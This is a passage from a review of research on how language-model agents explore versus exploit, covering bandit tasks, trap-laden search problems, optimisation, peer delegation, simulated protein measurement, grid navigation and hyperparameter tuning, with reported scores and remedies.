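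A simpler remedy is to start at a high temperature and lower it gradually. For Llama in the five-arm task, lowering the temperature from 2 to 0 removed the suffix failures and cut regret to 37.2. It made no difference for Qwen, which still failed in 90 per cent of runs. Qwen's preference for one button must have been so strong that even a temperature of 2 hardly affected it.

In text-adventure games, where the agent has to invent its actions, scoring the candidate actions is essential. On a set of cooking games, DORA raised Qwen2.5 7B's game score from 29.2 to 45.4 per cent, while choosing at random from the same kind of candidate list lowered it to 15.3 per cent. DORA needs access to token probabilities, so it does not work with most closed models.

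Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, go further and hand the choice to a bandit algorithm. Their agents solve a series of tasks with software tools. The language model reasons about the next step as usual. The program then takes the model's internal activity at the point where it would name a tool, a list of numbers u, and scores each tool a:

score(a) = θₐ · u + α · √( uᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ u )

The first term predicts the tool's reward in the current situation from θₐ, a list of weights that the program updates after each use of the tool. The second term is an exploration bonus. The matrix Aₐ records the situations in which the agent has already used the tool, so the bonus is large when the current situation is unlike them. The formula adapts UCB to choices that depend on context, and it lets the agent use experience from one task in the next.

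The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B on four sets of tasks, measuring the F1 score, which is high only if the agent picks most of the right tools and few wrong ones. The method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.520 when the model chose for itself to 0.585 on one set, and from 0.272 to 0.366 on another. It had the best score in seven of the eight combinations of model and task set.

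These gains are only indirect evidence about greediness. Yu and colleagues did not measure how many tools the agents tried, and the program also learned which tools tend to be right, which would help even without an exploration bonus. It learned this by having each choice checked immediately against a known list of correct tools. An agent working on a new problem rarely gets such prompt and reliable feedback.

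## Search, measurement and delegation tasks beyond bandits

In most practical tasks, the agent has to come up with the next experiment, query or program itself instead of choosing from a short list, and there are far more possibilities than it could try. Agents often stay close to what they have already tried in these tasks too, but greediness, meaning attraction to a high reward, is only one possible reason. An agent may also change each attempt only slightly whatever the result, rely on beliefs from its training, or lose track of what it has tried.

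### Searches with deliberate traps

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models three search tasks in which a mediocre solution is easy to find but the best one is hard to find. The score is the best value found within a fixed number of queries, divided by the highest possible value, so an agent gains nothing by repeating a query.

- **Hidden curve:** the agent queries points between 0 and 10 to find the top of a curve. Seven hills have heights of at most 5, and one very narrow peak has a height of 20.
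- **Tree:** the agent starts at the root and can query only nodes next to those it already knows. Three of the six entrances are traps, where values start at 2, rise by 1 for six steps and then creep up to about 16. Behind the other three, values start at 1 and rise by 4 at every step to 45.
- **Logic:** the agent sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which holds only if four particular switches are all right.

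The researchers compared the models with baselines written in a few lines of code. For the hidden curve, the baseline spreads 80 per cent of its queries over the whole range and places the rest near the best point found so far. The table gives scores with 36 queries, averaged over at least 40 runs.

| Agent | Hidden curve | Tree | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
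| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Baseline | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

None of the models beat a baseline on any task. The comparison somewhat favours the baselines, because their designers knew what kind of traps the tasks contained. GPT-5 did worse on the tree than the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, although *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* had found that models with better language understanding and reasoning tend to explore better. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's scores.

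The hidden curve gives the best evidence of greediness. An agent stuck on the tallest ordinary hill scores 0.25, so Qwen2.5 7B must have missed the narrow peak in most runs. In one failed run with 48 queries, the first six queries covered the range and the other 42 clustered around lower hills. If all 48 had been evenly spaced, they would certainly have found a value above all those hills.

On the logic task, Qwen changed only a few switches from one query to the next. This local search works badly because the most valuable condition gives no partial credit, so an agent with three of the four switches right gets no sign that it is close. Choosing settings at random would meet the condition at least once in 36 queries about 90 per cent of the time.

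The failure on the tree looks more like poor planning. One step past the entrance, a good branch has a value of 5 and a trap has a value of 3. An agent could therefore check all six entrances with 12 queries and reach a value of 45 with ten more. In a failed run, Qwen instead chose a branch and followed it to the end, however poor its values were.

### Why separate runs help

JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the queries among two, three or four independent runs and kept the best result. This raised most of the models' scores, even though splitting can't improve on an ideal single run, which could make all the same queries itself.

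A simple calculation for the tree shows how. Suppose an agent ignores the values, picks an entrance at random, follows one branch until it ends or the queries run out, and then stops. The table compares its expected score with the models' scores for the same total of 48 queries.

| Agent | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random branch per run | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
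| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Twelve queries are just enough to reach the end of a good branch. With four runs, an agent that enters a trap wastes only a quarter of its queries before it has to start again, and the chance of entering four traps in a row is one in 16. The close match with the two smaller models suggests that they stuck with whichever branch they entered, whether or not its values were high.

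GPT-5's lower scores could mean that it chose the traps because their entrances have a value of 2 and the other entrances 1. But it could also have chosen them because it reasonably believed that longer branches could hold higher values. The prompt shows the whole tree, in which the trap branches are much longer than the others, and states that neighbouring values differ by at most 4.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also give a general condition. If q(x) is the chance of success with budget x, splitting the budget into p runs helps when

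1 − (1 − q(x/p))ᵖ > q(x)

Suppose a full run succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a quarter-length run 15 per cent. Four quarter-length runs then succeed at least once 48 per cent of the time. Splitting a run helps agents that use extra queries poorly, as long as their chance of success is low. It helps less when an agent already does well. On the logic task, GPT-5 scored 0.78 with one run and 0.76 with four.

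The other remedy replaces the history with a summary at regular intervals. With four summaries, Qwen2.5 7B's score over 48 queries rose from 0.33 to 0.52 on the hidden curve, from 0.71 to 0.82 on the tree and from 0.45 to 0.66 on the logic task. The summaries contain no new results, but they help with planning. For the hidden curve, they list the queried points in order, list the gaps between them and include a question about whether the model is stuck near a local maximum. The improvement could come from this help or from removing a long history that the model would otherwise imitate.

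### Staying near the best point

A model whose search clusters around one spot could be following either the best result so far or the latest one. To tell which, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, showed models ten random points on a simple bowl-shaped function and asked for five more. In every case, the model's next proposal was closest to the best point so far, not the most recent one. The models still did this when prompted to act as a Bayesian optimiser, which also samples uncertain regions.

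The models therefore responded to the values, as a greedy agent does. But on a bowl-shaped function, moving close to the best point is a good strategy. It becomes a fault only when a better region lies elsewhere, so the researchers also tested 50-step searches on harder functions. The prompt gave only the bounds and the past results. The table compares the average of three models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) with CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that samples points from a cloud that it gradually moves and reshapes. Coverage is the share of the search area that the agent probed.

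| Problems | Wins, models against CMA-ES | Coverage, models | Coverage, CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 formulas with many low points | 82–18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 problems based on physical systems | 40–60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 benchmark problems in five dimensions | 13–35 | 20% | 41% |

Staying near the best point worked well on the formulas, where many low points were good enough, but badly on the physical problems, where the best points were isolated. The textbook Greedy algorithm's success in bandits also depends on having many good options.

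Coverage also varied within a single model, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro probing 71 per cent of the area on the formulas but only 14 per cent on the physical problems. Wide coverage was not enough for success. Putting the models inside a tree-search program raised average coverage to between 79 and 96 per cent, but the combination did worse than the models alone on most problems.

### Choosing which peer to trust

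Delegation is closer to a bandit, because the agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of peers. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 50 choices between peer A, which answered 60 per cent of arithmetic questions correctly, and peer B, which answered 50 per cent correctly. The models committed early to one peer, sometimes B, even though the prompt listed each peer's attempts and success rate and included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

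Choices were just as lopsided when both peers were equally good. Greedy lock-in after early luck can explain this.

Greediness doesn't explain all of Qwen's behaviour. Even when Peer A was right only 10 per cent of the time and Peer B 50 per cent, Qwen frequently gave nearly all the questions to Peer A. The textbook Greedy algorithm would get stuck on Peer A in only about one run in eight. Qwen may have preferred the label "Peer A" or the peer listed first, much as neutral-looking labels can influence choices in bandits. Swapping the names and their order would test this.

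In another version, peer A was right 60 per cent of the time and peer B 40 per cent. In 50 per cent of runs, Qwen mostly chose B in the last ten rounds, which is no better than picking a peer by coin toss and staying with it. That share fell to 23 per cent when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a program calculated the scores and Qwen only had to choose. Qwen could act on an exploration score but did not reliably calculate one. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash had done worse with similar help, but it had 20 actions and still had to add the two terms of each score.

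The researchers also let GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B and two other small models consult one another on difficult science questions. GPT-5 chose Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the most useful of the small models, but GPT-5 chose the others only three times, which is too few to tell.

### Too many repeat measurements, or too few

*Explore or Confirm?* simulates a laboratory searching for a good protein. Each candidate is one of 160,000 possible four-letter strings, but only 7 per cent of them work, and the program rejects orders for the rest. The agent can make 60 noisy measurements, four per round, and then nominates one candidate. Its result depends only on the nominee's true value, so measuring a good candidate again just improves the estimate of that candidate's value.

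The study's main measure is the re-testing share, the fraction of measurements that go to a candidate the agent has already ordered. The table gives results for a computer-generated set of candidates where the highest possible value is 8.76. It also splits each agent's shortfall into exploration loss (from not measuring the best candidates) and selection loss (from nominating the wrong one of those measured). The guessing rule tries one-letter changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate once per round.

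| Agent | Re-testing share | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Value of nominee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 7.87 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite fault to greediness. It explored about as well as the guessing rule but repeated too few measurements. In 78 per cent of its runs, it nominated a candidate it had measured only once, so a lucky reading could easily mislead it. Replacing its last round with re-tests of its three best candidates recovered only about a quarter of its selection loss, because it had too many single readings to check at the end.

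The models differed even more on data from a real protein, with the letters scrambled so that they could not recall the answers. In 60 measurements, DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of 2.4 different candidates and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.9, while GPT-6.1 Sol tried 45.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.9. So not all language models have low coverage. A recent release date doesn't guarantee high coverage either, since Claude Opus 4.7 dates from the same month as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Although Gemini 3.1 Pro tried many candidates, it chose a worse nominee than the guessing rule did (4.90 against 6.09), mostly because it never measured the best ones.

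The three models with high re-testing shares look greedy, but several findings complicate that reading:

- The models were not just being careful about noise. With exact readings, where a repeat reveals nothing, Opus still spent 53 per cent of its measurements on re-tests, DeepSeek 88 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 93 per cent.
- High readings did not attract all the repeats. Many went to the starting candidate, which was only of middling quality and whose value the prompt already gave. Leaving these out lowers the three shares to between 63 and 70 per cent.
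- The models were short of ideas. When the prompt listed ten promising untried candidates, re-testing fell by 18 to 31 percentage points. A table of averages or a description of how the candidates' values worked changed it by at most five.

The list of candidates also raised the value of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and DeepSeek V3.1's nominees by more than three points on the protein data. Models could propose good options in Harris and Slivkins's film task because they knew about films, but they had no relevant knowledge to use with scrambled letters.

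A shortage of ideas explains only part of the re-testing. Even with the list, roughly 57 to 68 per cent of the three models' measurements were re-tests, compared with 24 to 38 per cent for the simple rules that the researchers used as a standard. Greediness or a habit of copying earlier orders could account for some of the rest, but the re-testing share does not distinguish between them because it counts repeats of good and bad candidates alike.

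Turning on reasoning made Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash try four to seven more candidates per run, but the candidates they nominated got worse. The additional candidates were not good enough to justify measuring them.

### Exploration errors without rewards

An agent can also keep going back to the same places when there is no reward to attract it. Park and colleagues detect this in their grid maps from the agent's moves alone. Checking whether each move brings the agent closer to a useful destination is not enough, because an agent could wander back and forth between two distant destinations and always be getting closer to one of them. When there are several destinations, the researchers therefore also calculate a "stale score" from the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

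S = (connections used − cells visited + 1) + (excess crossings) + (excess visits)

The term in the first brackets counts closed loops. An agent can use each connection and each cell twice, which lets it back out of a dead end without penalty. Any further use counts as excess. A move that raises S is an error. For example, if an agent walks from cell X to cell Y, back to X and then to Y again, the third crossing is an error.

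Equally successful agents can differ widely in how much they explore beyond what the task requires. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every map, but in the second half of a run Gemini kept visiting new cells on its way to known goals, while Claude tended to head straight for them.

For weaker models, a better record of the map made a large difference:

| Model | Record supplied | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
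|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | no | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | yes | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |

The record contained only what the agent had already seen, so many of the errors must have come from poor memory or planning. Greediness is an unlikely cause because the maps contain no rewards that vary in size. Telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration also helped, raising its success rate from 63 to 80 per cent, while telling it to prioritise exploitation lowered the rate to 50 per cent.

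The maps normally label tasks with meaningless symbols. When Park and colleagues used steps in cooking pasta instead, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15 to 45 per cent, so familiar words can guide a model's search. They can also narrow it, as with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose success rate stayed at 25 per cent while it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors.

Some newer models still keep returning to places they have already seen. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents move over a hidden image of a handwritten digit and see only part of it at a time. Claude Fable 5 uncovered 77 to 82 per cent of the digit's strokes and seldom returned to the same place. In one of the harder versions, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 61 moves, 46 per cent of which were revisits, even though it had a map of where it had been. It got no reward for going back, so this is a failure of planning.

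### Coding, tuning and agents with tools

In practical work, a model's prior knowledge can narrow its search before it has seen any results. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) had agents tune the settings of XGBoost, a program that makes predictions by combining many decision trees. The first round of proposals brought most of the improvement, and every version of the agent ended up with similar, conventional settings, such as trees five to seven levels deep. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search algorithm, found an unconventional combination of settings that no agent discovered, with trees eight levels deep.

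The study also compared two rules for accepting a proposal. The greedy rule keeps a change only if it improves the result, while simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that makes it worse to escape a dead end. Switching between them changed the average accuracy score by only 0.0001 because the model kept proposing the same kind of settings.

Redko and colleagues found a similar pattern in code for graphics chips. Models reused the same generic settings for inputs of different sizes, even when the prompt specified the size. For uncommon sizes, a conventional search program produced faster code than the language-model agent in about 70 per cent of cases. Letting models retry with feedback generally increased the number of working programs in CUDA, a widely used language, but reduced it in a rarer one. In both studies, the agents persisted because of what they had learned in training,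 whereas a greedy agent persists because of rewards it has just received.

Agents that can run code have done better. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a fixed number of trials on problems such as designing molecules, laying out chips and tuning databases. They compared a version that read the past results and named the next candidate directly with one that could first write programs, analyse the results and use other tools. The tools raised the model's score in all five areas, for example from 0.460 to 0.661 on mathematical test functions and from 0.565 to 0.840 on molecules. With them, it also beat the best conventional algorithm in every area except database tuning.

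These scores are good evidence that a language-model agent can search effectively, but they do not measure exploration directly. Chen and colleagues base 70 per cent of the score on the best result so far, averaged over the whole run, and 30 per cent on the final best result. An agent that makes a good first guess from prior knowledge therefore scores well even if it explores little afterwards.
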